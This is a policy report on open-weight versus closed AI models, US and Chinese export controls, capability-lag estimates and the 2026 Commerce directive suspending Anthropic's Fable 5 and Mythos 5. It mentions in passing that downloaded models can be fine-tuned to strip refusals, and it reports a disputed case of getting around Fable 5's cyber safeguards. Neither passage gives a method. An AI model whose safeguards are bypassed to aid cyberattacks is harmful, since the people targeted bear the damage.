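# Export Controls and Open-Weight AI Models: The Split Between the United States and China

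## Open models, export controls and how American and Chinese releases diverged

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, including its weights, the numbers it learned during training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet. American companies keep nearly all of their strongest models closed, while Chinese companies publish most of theirs. Both governments have considered restricting what crosses their borders. The United States already uses export controls to keep advanced AI chips out of China. These controls require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods or technology abroad. It is much less clear what they can do about a model file that is already public.

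### What a downloader can do that a customer cannot

Training a language model means running large amounts of text through a program and adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. After training, the weights stay fixed and can be saved as a file, and anyone who loads that file onto enough chips can ask the model questions. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Meta advertises it for Apple's Mac Studio desktops. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts that Chinese company's flagship in the three-trillion-weight class, which requires much more hardware.

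Customers of a closed model never receive the model's weights. They send questions to the developer's servers, usually through an API (an interface that lets one company's software call another's), and get answers back. The developer can therefore refuse a request, watch for abuse, raise the price, close the account or retire the model. It has no such control over someone who has downloaded a model's weights. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond DeepSeek* that people who have the weights can run the model outside the developer's app or API, adapt it, and keep their data on their own systems. When Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, it reported that its customers wanted to do the same (Amazon, 2026).

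Adapting a model mostly means fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. A start-up that wants a legal assistant can train a general model on legal work for a small part of what the original cost. Some closed developers sell a limited form of fine-tuning, but they decide what it may change. Someone who downloads an open model makes that decision alone, and can train away the model's refusals as easily as add a skill. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can modify open models to suit their needs and can also remove the guardrails.

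Models vary in how open they are. Few developers publish the training data and code that a full "open source" release would need, and some attach licences that forbid certain uses. These licences are legal restrictions and don't technically prevent someone who has the model file from using it in forbidden ways.

A developer cannot recall an open model after publishing it. The developer can delete the model's page on Hugging Face, the website where most open models appear, but downloaded copies still work because they run without a connection to the developer. People who have copies can also upload them elsewhere or publish altered versions under new names. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that no central source records where open models end up, and that there are only partial signs, such as download counts.

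Keeping a closed model's weights secret does not fully protect it, because other developers can still distill it by training their own models on its answers, which its owner sells. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) describes the main accusations: OpenAI accused the Chinese start-up DeepSeek of distillation in early 2025, and in 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of doing it on a large scale.

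### Export controls before AI models

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues most US export controls. Its licensing system suits computer chips fairly well because chips are physical objects, few companies can make the best ones, and each sale has a seller who can check the buyer and whom the government can punish. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of chipmaking equipment and the most powerful chips for training language models. These rules make strong models harder to train but don't restrict models that already exist.

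Export controls have little to act on when a model's weights are published, because there is no sale or named buyer and anyone can download them. American export controls also govern only what leaves the United States. They could in principle stop an American company from publishing weights, but a model that a company in Beijing puts online is China's export and, for the United States, closer to an import.

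### How the two countries came apart

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the chip controls. Meinhardt and colleagues describe the two events as a double shock for Chinese developers, who were behind in the technology and cut off from the best hardware for catching up. In 2023 Meta, an American company and then the leading publisher of open models, began publishing the weights of its Llama models. A number of Chinese laboratories built their first language models on Llama or on its design.

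Chinese companies soon had their own model families, including Alibaba's Qwen, but released them with some caution. Alibaba limited certain sizes of its 2024 model Qwen 2.5 to research use, and the licence for DeepSeek's December 2024 model V3 restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use.

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Its MIT licence permits almost any use. The chip maker Nvidia then lost more market value in one day than any other company in US stock market history. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, R1 appealed to users because it was free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough for much of what they wanted, though it was not the best model for every purpose.

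Other Chinese companies changed course within months. Baidu, whose chief executive had been among China's loudest advocates of closed models, released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K2, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released GLM-4.5. By 4 December 2025, 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the best American open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that developers can game such leaderboards, but gaming is unlikely to explain a margin of 22 models.

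Meta, by contrast, began keeping its newest models closed. It published Llama 4 in April 2025, but a year later offered its successor, Muse Spark, only through an API. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, in October 2026 and kept it closed for reasons of security and performance. Meta published the weights of the older Muse Spark that month. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the open model as version 1.2 and describes the fine-tuning tools released with it.

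### Why a company publishes or withholds

Companies have a commercial reason to withhold their models' weights. Kotasthane and colleagues cite an estimate of about $200 million for training a leading open-weight model in 2026, and a company that releases the weights lets every hosting firm sell the same model without having paid to train it. Hosting is already a large business. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, handles over 40 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. The paper also reports that this has made investors in closed laboratories fear that if open models stay good enough at a fraction of the price, models will become a commodity and profit margins will disappear.

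Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, has argued both for and against publishing models. In March 2024, when Moonshot's models were closed, Yang said that for the owner of a leading model "open-sourcing it would very likely be irrational", though laggards might do it. In August 2025, after the release of Kimi K2, Yang said that publishing does little to improve the base model but brings in customers who build products on top of it.

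Meta's record fits the 2024 argument fairly well. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta published, scored about nine points below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model that Anthropic had released six weeks earlier. Muse Spark, which Meta at first withheld, came within about a point of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Moonshot itself no longer fits the argument. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored the model at 55, above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 53 and below only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Moonshot still published the weights, after selling access to the model through its own API for twelve days at half the price of Opus 5.5, so a company can publish a model and still charge for running it.

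The finances of open models are different for a company with a cloud business. Alibaba rents out computers, and its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open models pay off by raising demand for training and for running models. Its cloud revenue grew 34% in the year to the September 2025 quarter, which Kotasthane and colleagues attribute in good part to developers who use free Qwen models on Alibaba's paid machines. Amazon, which owns the cloud business AWS, is in much the same position. According to Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*, AWS said that customers had specifically asked for an open-weight model from an American provider. So part of what looks like a national difference is probably a difference in what each company sells, since OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money mainly from access to their models, while Alibaba and Amazon do not.

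Chinese laboratories also have reasons for releasing open models that have little to do with revenue. Their researchers gain standing abroad, and the laboratories learn from one another's published work. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese developer 01.AI, compares this sharing to a study group and says Chinese companies do it because they could not win with closed models. Support from the Chinese government has also helped.

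### Who publishes what in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their flagship models closed, as Meta does with Muse Wonder. In China, Moonshot released the weights of its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Hugging Face in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Z.ai and DeepSeek also publish the weights of their main models.

The split is a strong tendency among leading models, but it has substantial exceptions, and no law in either country produced it. Besides Ergo and Muse Spark Open, American open releases include OpenAI's gpt-oss models, Google's Gemma family and models from Nvidia. In China, ByteDance keeps the main models behind its popular Doubao assistant closed. Alibaba, the most prolific Chinese publisher, has sold some of its stronger models, including Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, only through an API.

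### How far open models trail closed ones

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a given level of ability and an open one matching it. Epoch AI estimates it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from dozens of standard tests into one scale.

Epoch's seven-month figure, from January 2026, compares Chinese and American models. For each day since 2023, Epoch took the best Chinese model and counted back to the last day when the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap ranged from 4 to 14 months. Epoch noted that this gap resembles the one between open and closed models, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed, but the two are measured separately.

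Epoch's direct comparison, published in May 2026, measured the best open model on each date against earlier closed leaders. Because the index has some statistical uncertainty, Epoch recalculated it many times from randomly redrawn test results and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. This generous rule gives an average lag of four months. If the open model's best estimate must be higher than the closed model's, the lag is six months. Most of the difference between four months and seven probably comes from the 5% rule and from the slow early period, when no Chinese model passed GPT-4 until 14 months after its release.

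Epoch AI had published no newer general figure by late November, though its *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months for cyber skills alone. The newest general numbers are in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka used a different index, from Artificial Analysis, and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score.

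| Comparison | Period or date | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese model against best American | 2023 to January 2026 | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Best open model against best closed | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Best open model against best closed | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average (6 on the stricter rule) | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro against best closed | 4 November 2026, day of release | 64 days | Raschka |
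| Kimi K3.1 Pro against best closed | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo against best closed | 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |

The two Kimi rows show why these figures are easy to misuse. The lag is shortest on the day an open model comes out and grows daily until the next one, so a release-day figure will look better than an average over months. Raschka's release-day figures show no clear trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But the leading open model, once American, is now Chinese, and by this measure the best American one is about three months behind it.

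All of these estimates may be too short. Epoch gives two reasons. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, which their developers may have tuned them for, and closed laboratories do not always release their best models. Amazon's results for Ergo illustrate the first reason. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and beat both Claude Opus 5.5 (71.3) and GPT-6 Astra (71.2). On software tasks that Amazon drew from its own businesses and kept out of training data, Kimi scored 58.6, Opus 85.3 and Astra 80.8. Amazon has an obvious interest in where Ergo ranks on that private test, but less interest in how far Kimi falls behind the closed models. Kimi still scored slightly higher on the private test than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April.

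Open-weight models trail the best closed models by three to seven months, so before the end of 2027 anyone will probably be able to download a model, quite possibly a Chinese one, that can do much of what the best closed models can do today. The American and Chinese governments, and countries that build neither kind of model, must therefore consider what dangers the split creates and whether export controls can govern published weights.

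## What American export law covers and what it leaves out

The American government can require a licence before a company sends a closed model's weights abroad, but its rules exempt weights that anyone can download. Lawyers disagree about whether the rules apply when foreigners use a model over the internet and its weights stay on an American server. In June 2026 the government treated that use as an export, and Anthropic switched off its two newest models for customers everywhere.

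### Items, exports and deemed exports

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president the power to regulate exports. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises most of that power through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commodities, software and technology. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Act defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of another item. A chip, for example, is a commodity, and the blueprints for making it are technology. BIS treated model weights as technology when it first added them to its control list in January 2025.

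BIS can require a licence because of what an item is. Each entry on its Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and its own licensing rules. BIS can also require a licence because of who will receive an item or what they will do with it, even if the item is not on the list. Sometimes it does this by privately sending a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes the requirement immediately. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

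Sending an item out of the United States is an export, whether it is shipped or emailed. The regulations also treat releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Foreign persons are, broadly, people who are neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents, and organisations not incorporated in the United States. For example, if an Indian engineer on a work visa opens a file of controlled technology in San Francisco, the engineer's employer has exported it to India.

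Whether the deemed-export rule applies depends largely on what counts as a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release. Potential access to technology is not a release either, because it does not reveal the technology. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, the form of a program that a computer runs.

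### How publication takes a file outside the rules

Under section 734.7 of the EAR, published software and technology are not subject to the regulations. They count as published once the public can get them and is free to pass them on, and posting a file on a public website is enough. After that, nobody needs an EAR licence to send the file to any country or show it to a foreign colleague. Harvard Law Review links the exclusion to the constitutional protection of free speech.

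The test is whether the public can get the file, regardless of how powerful or dangerous its contents are. Weights can therefore be subject to the EAR while they sit on a company's servers and fall outside it once the company posts them publicly. Standard open licences such as MIT, which DeepSeek used for R1, clearly meet the condition on redistribution. Licences that limit redistribution, such as the one for DeepSeek's V3, fit it less well.

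### The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion

Until 2025 the control list had no entry for model weights. In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added one through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which also widened the controls on chips. The entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the "parameters" of advanced closed models, and BIS defined parameters as any values learned during training. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply.

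BIS chose to control weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Developers often publish a model's design, or others can work it out, but producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. BIS also worried that a single theft could spread the weights around the world and make a model's safeguards easier to remove.

The entry applied to models trained with 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) or more computational operations. BIS used computation as a rough measure of a model's ability and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. It did not set the threshold lower because weaker models were already stored worldwide and available from foreign suppliers. Fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the training data did not.

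A company needed a licence to send such weights to any country, and BIS would apply a presumption of refusal for most destinations. Organisations based in the United States or in 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Britain, Germany and Taiwan, could receive the weights without a licence if they took specified security measures. They could also store them in third countries, except Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, which include China. American and allied companies also needed no licence to share weights with their own foreign employees.

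BIS wrote that the Diffusion Framework imposed "no new restrictions" on user applications and APIs. It presented this as an advantage because foreign customers could keep using the most advanced American models over the internet while the model weights stayed in secure places.

#### Published weights, weaker closed models and derived models

The entry did not cover weights published in the sense of section 734.7. BIS also exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one, because nobody would have a reason to steal them. A closed model qualified if it was trained on fewer operations than it would take to build one that matched the best published model on a combination of widely used benchmarks. Companies could classify their own models or ask BIS to do it, with the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy supplying technical opinions.

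Under this exemption, the control would have covered fewer models each time someone in any country published a stronger one. If the Diffusion Framework had been in force in November 2026, the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro by Moonshot, a Beijing company, might have ended the licence requirement for exporting the weights of two Californian models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which Kimi outscored on one index. Whether it did would have depended on how much computing a model of Kimi's level needs.

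BIS also set a limit for anyone who downloads an open model, trains it further and keeps the result private. It allowed extra training of up to 2 × 10^25 operations, or up to 25% of the computing needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. If matching that model took 2 × 10^26 operations, a company could add 5 × 10^25 without bringing the result under the control. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so the limit would have mattered only to companies using an open model as the starting point for a large new one.

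#### Weights made in other countries

The Diffusion Framework also covered some weights produced outside the United States. BIS reasoned that training with more than 10^26 operations requires advanced chips, and that many foreign developers use chips made with American technology. A "foreign direct product rule" made closed weights above that threshold subject to the EAR if they were produced abroad on specified chips or computers that were themselves subject to the EAR. A company in the Gulf that trained such a model on Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a neighbouring country.

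The company could escape the requirement by publishing the weights. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, called this an overlooked flaw. It warned that countries other than close US allies would have a reason to turn to open models, and that China, which publishes the most of them, could end up leading. BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody can say how many developers would have published their weights to avoid the requirement.

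#### Why BIS spared open models

BIS exempted published weights in part because it knew of no open model trained on more than 10^26 operations. It also judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, partly because their developers had used less computing power and partly because closed developers kept their better methods secret. It concluded that the economic and social benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for now.

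Most of its examples of those benefits involved small organisations. Independent researchers can study an open model's safety and develop defences against cyberattacks, and small companies can build products that need expertise the large laboratories lack, such as translation software. Governments can also examine the model. A closed model's weights are available only to its developer, those who negotiate a deal with the developer, and anyone who steals them.

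Open models still trail closed ones by three to seven months, but that gap is a poor measure of how dangerous an open model is in absolute terms. BIS expected models trained with 10^26 operations to make threats to national security significantly easier to carry out. The Diffusion Framework would have exempted a published model with the same abilities. BIS acknowledged that the balance could change, and wrote that the government would keep monitoring open models and consider what action to take if the risks grew.

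### From non-enforcement to repeal

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Framework, the Trump administration's Commerce Department said in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and was rescinding it. The rule was still legally in effect in May 2026, although nobody was applying it, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Many accounts nevertheless treat the rule as having ended on the day of the press release. Commerce wrote on its web page that it had "announced" a rescission, but in the PDF of the same release it wrote "initiated". When GAO asked, Commerce replied that it had only begun the process and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

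The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed the Diffusion Framework on 19 November 2026, as part of a rule about remote access to chips. In that rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS stated that it had never enforced the framework. BIS kept a few provisions on chips but removed ECCN 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

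The control list therefore no longer has an entry for the weights of advanced models. Unpublished weights can still be subject to the EAR but, like other unlisted items, they normally need a licence only for embargoed countries, certain recipients such as foreign military-intelligence services, or certain uses. BIS can add a new entry or send a company an "is informed" letter.

### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

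The Trump administration had described its approach to American AI companies as removing burdens. An executive order of 2 June 2026 followed that approach by setting up voluntary cooperation with developers before they released new models. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model, with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. The Miami Herald cited a person close to the company as saying that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

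On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before any export, reexport, transfer or deemed export of the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

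Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order covered even its own foreign employees, whom the Diffusion Framework would have exempted. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night because it could not reliably tell which customers were foreign nationals. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

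Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarised the government's account, which came from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. The government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and according to Sacks the company refused.

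Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that withdrawing a model over one narrow weakness would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard were applied to everyone.

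The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he said that talks had "yielded significant progress" and that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards for releases. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the exemption also covered foreign employees of Anthropic and the listed organisations. The exemption did not cover Fable 5.

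Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The letter cited two legal grounds. The first, a section of the 2018 Act that Commerce had apparently never used before, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22 of the EAR, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for that concern, but found no precedent for using it to justify a licence requirement covering every foreigner in the world.

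Both grounds depend on an export taking place, but customers of a hosted model receive only its answers. BIS had addressed similar cases in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, and concluded that using software remotely is not an export if the provider does not transfer the underlying technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown infers that legislators thought existing law did not give BIS this power. The bill is weaker evidence of a gap in BIS's authority than the opinions are, because Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

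Commerce could argue that access to a model releases its technology because a rival can use that access to distill the model. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, which engineers can sometimes do with much effort. The EAR still does not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with a model a release.

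Rozenshtein raises a more promising argument, that a model's answer could itself be technology if it contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Just Security gives the example of a user in a restricted country who gets an American model to write code for a missile guidance system. The user clearly receives the answer, so the release requirement is met. But this argument would justify controlling particular answers, while Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and identified no controlled item that they would help make. To justify a complete ban on this basis, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

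The law is clearest for the weights. Giving a foreign engineer at Anthropic direct access to them is probably a release of technology. But Rozenshtein notes that a control limited to the weights would not affect ordinary customers and might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the model.

On the published rules and opinions, Commerce had the weaker case for treating customers' use as an export. Anthropic still complied within hours, because it would have risked prosecution by waiting for a court to rule. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers (The Next Web, 2026). A week later Commerce withdrew the requirement, which ended the shutdown but did not settle whether Commerce could issue such an order again.

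### One model, four routes

To see the differences, suppose a model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, twice the Diffusion Framework's threshold, and is stronger than any model already published.

| What happens | Under the Diffusion Framework, had BIS enforced it | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) An American company sends the closed file abroad | Licence needed everywhere, except for secure American and allied organisations | Licence needed only for certain countries, recipients or uses, or after a letter from BIS |
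| (b) An American company sells foreigners access over the internet | No new restriction | No licence under BIS's advisory opinions, but the June 2026 letter treated access as an export |
| (c) An American company publishes the weights | No licence | No licence |
| (d) A Chinese company publishes the weights and an American downloads them | No licence | No licence |

In case (a), technology leaves the country and someone abroad receives it, so the export rules fit well. If the buyer were a Brazilian company, BIS would have refused the licence by default under the Diffusion Framework. Today the American seller would normally need no licence, though it would need one if it knew that the file was going to a Chinese military-intelligence service.

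If the Brazilian company buys access instead, as in case (b), the weights stay in the United States under the seller's control. BIS left such access open in 2025 for that reason. The June directive makes this access less certain than it appears from the regulations.

The Diffusion Framework would have treated cases (a) and (c) differently, requiring a licence to send the file privately to one Brazilian company but not to publish it for everyone, including that company and the Chinese armed forces. The difference makes more sense given the limits of licensing, since BIS cannot keep a file from one buyer when everyone can download it. BIS could try to act before publication, while the file is still subject to the EAR, but it would have to narrow or work around the publication exclusion, and free-speech law might stop it.

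Case (d) happened the day after the directive to Anthropic, when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and advertised it as available across borders (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*). An American company that downloads such a model brings a file into the United States and sends nothing out. There is no deemed export either, because the company is receiving technology from a foreign company, not releasing it to one. The Entity List, BIS's register of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, does not change this, because it restricts what Americans supply to those organisations. To stop the download, the government would need a different kind of power, such as import controls or sanctions.

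The foreign direct product rule does not offer a way round this. If the Chinese company had trained the model on chips subject to the EAR, the Diffusion Framework would have covered the weights only until the company published them. Even without the exemption for published weights, the company would have had to apply for a licence from China, where it had little reason to do so, and a later penalty would not have removed the copies.

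Export rules would matter again only if the American company built something new from the downloaded model and sent it abroad. Under the Diffusion Framework, the company would have needed a licence if it had added a great deal of training and kept the result closed. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if governments apply them at the right points. For a model made in China, those points come before publication, while the developer still needs chips and computing power from abroad.

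## What China promotes and what it may restrict

The Chinese government can stop a Chinese company from publishing its model, which American export law cannot do. So far it has allowed the leading releases. In October 2026 two ministries proposed adding China's most advanced AI models to the country's list of controlled exports, but promised an automatic licence to companies that publish their weights. Until the ministries finalise the list, companies must register before they export anything on the draft list.

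### The official case for openness

Chinese officials favoured open source before large language models existed. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) traces the current slogan, "open source and openness", to a 2017 national AI plan, where it referred to sharing technology in general. The Five-Year Plan for 2021 to 2025 encouraged companies to open their source code. Today the slogan refers mainly to open weights. Xi Jinping repeated it at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, when he called to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing".

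Chinese officials often present openness as help for poorer countries. In its "AI+" plan of August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, promised to help Global South countries strengthen their AI capabilities. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, issued a month earlier, called for cross-border open-source communities. At the 2026 conference, 29 countries became founding members of a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, whose stated aim is to close the "intelligence gap" for developing countries.

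*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) compares the organisation with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also set up before the United States offered an alternative. The bank had to finance projects one by one, but China's models are already online, so countries can use them without joining the organisation. Membership may bring other advantages, since the Commerce Ministry said in October that it would ease exports of technology that members need for training, sharing and joint rule-making.

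Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, argues that China will gain influence as other countries adopt its models, because those countries will also accept the technical standards and norms that come with them. Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules".

### Self-reliance, chips and offline use

Cheung and Wang argue that China supports open weights mainly because it is short of computing power, and outside developers who improve a published model make up for part of that shortage. Publication also helps Chinese chipmakers. Much AI software depends on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which makes it hard to switch to another company's chips. Once a model's weights are public, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers can tune their products to it directly. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May that Chinese products were rapidly eroding Nvidia's advantage, though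 it still took four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's.

Zhang and a co-author, Xu Lei, add an argument about sovereignty. A Chinese agency that relied on a foreign closed model would send its data abroad, could not inspect the system and might lose access at any time. A closed Chinese model would solve the first two problems, but its owner could still cut off the service. An agency that holds the weights can run the model offline and fine-tune it on classified data. Cheung and Wang apply the same argument to banks and the armed forces.

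These are good reasons for Chinese institutions to possess the weights, but weaker reasons to publish them. A ministry could buy a private copy from DeepSeek, and DeepSeek could give Huawei early access under a contract. Publication spares China's many thousands of agencies and firms from negotiating for access. But the commercial and diplomatic benefits, and the free help from foreign developers, depend on worldwide release. If Chinese leaders came to value those less, they could keep a model within China and still have most of the self-reliance.

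Chinese state media also make a safety argument for openness. Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, points out in its commentary on the October proposal, *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), that testing a model costs far less than training one, so published weights let more research institutes and governments look for dangers. That is true, but nobody can recall the weights if testing reveals a danger.

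### The pressure towards control

The second of the four points in Xi's July speech was about risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster connects it to Xi's 2014 formula that development is the foundation of security and security is a precondition of development. China's regulation on generative AI also commits the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". Officials recognise that these aims can conflict but insist on pursuing both, so a speech that praises open source doesn't show what they will do about a dangerous model.

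#### What scholars propose

Several Chinese legal scholars want tiered governance, in which the rules for releasing a model depend on how sensitive it is. Chen Bing of Nankai University set out a version in May 2026 at a roundtable that the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court convened. Chen's three tiers, as Cheung and Wang describe them, are:

- Developers of basic and general-purpose open-source technology would file information with a regulator.
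- Developers of strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and have to pass a security assessment.
- Developers of core technology that bears on national security would in principle not publish it, or would do so only within strict limits.

Another scholar, Huang Li, proposes a list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or help them find weaknesses in computer systems. Read literally, the second test would cover most strong coding models, because they can find some software flaws.

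None of this is law. The court hosted Chen's talk but did not endorse the scheme. Zhou Hui, another supporter of tiers, led the group that wrote the Model Law on Artificial Intelligence, but it is an academic draft that no state body commissioned.

#### What officials reportedly discussed

In July 2026 Reuters reported, from unnamed sources, that Chinese authorities had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The report, carried by the Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), linked the talks to concern about American models such as Anthropic's Mythos. The Commerce Ministry led the talks, which covered both open and closed models, according to *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026). Officials also discussed making the leak or theft of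 AI technology a national security offence and limiting who may fund Chinese AI start-ups. It was unclear whether the measures would cover existing models or take effect at all.

The October proposal makes this report more believable. According to Yuyuan Tantian, officials began preparing the proposal in the first half of the year and consulted leading companies. Two lawyers who took part said that the technical criteria kept changing to follow the industry, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns.

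### The law that could carry limits

China controls technology exports through its Foreign Trade Law and regulations on importing and exporting technology. Under these, the commerce and science ministries keep a Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Export. Exporters may not export prohibited technologies, need a licence for restricted ones, and can freely export technologies that are not in the catalogue.

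The ministries have revised the catalogue several times since 2001. In July 2025 they added methods for making battery cathodes and for extracting lithium and gallium, and dropped controls on traditional Chinese architectural techniques, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. The ministries can therefore extend controls to a new industry by revising the catalogue, without waiting for a new law on AI.

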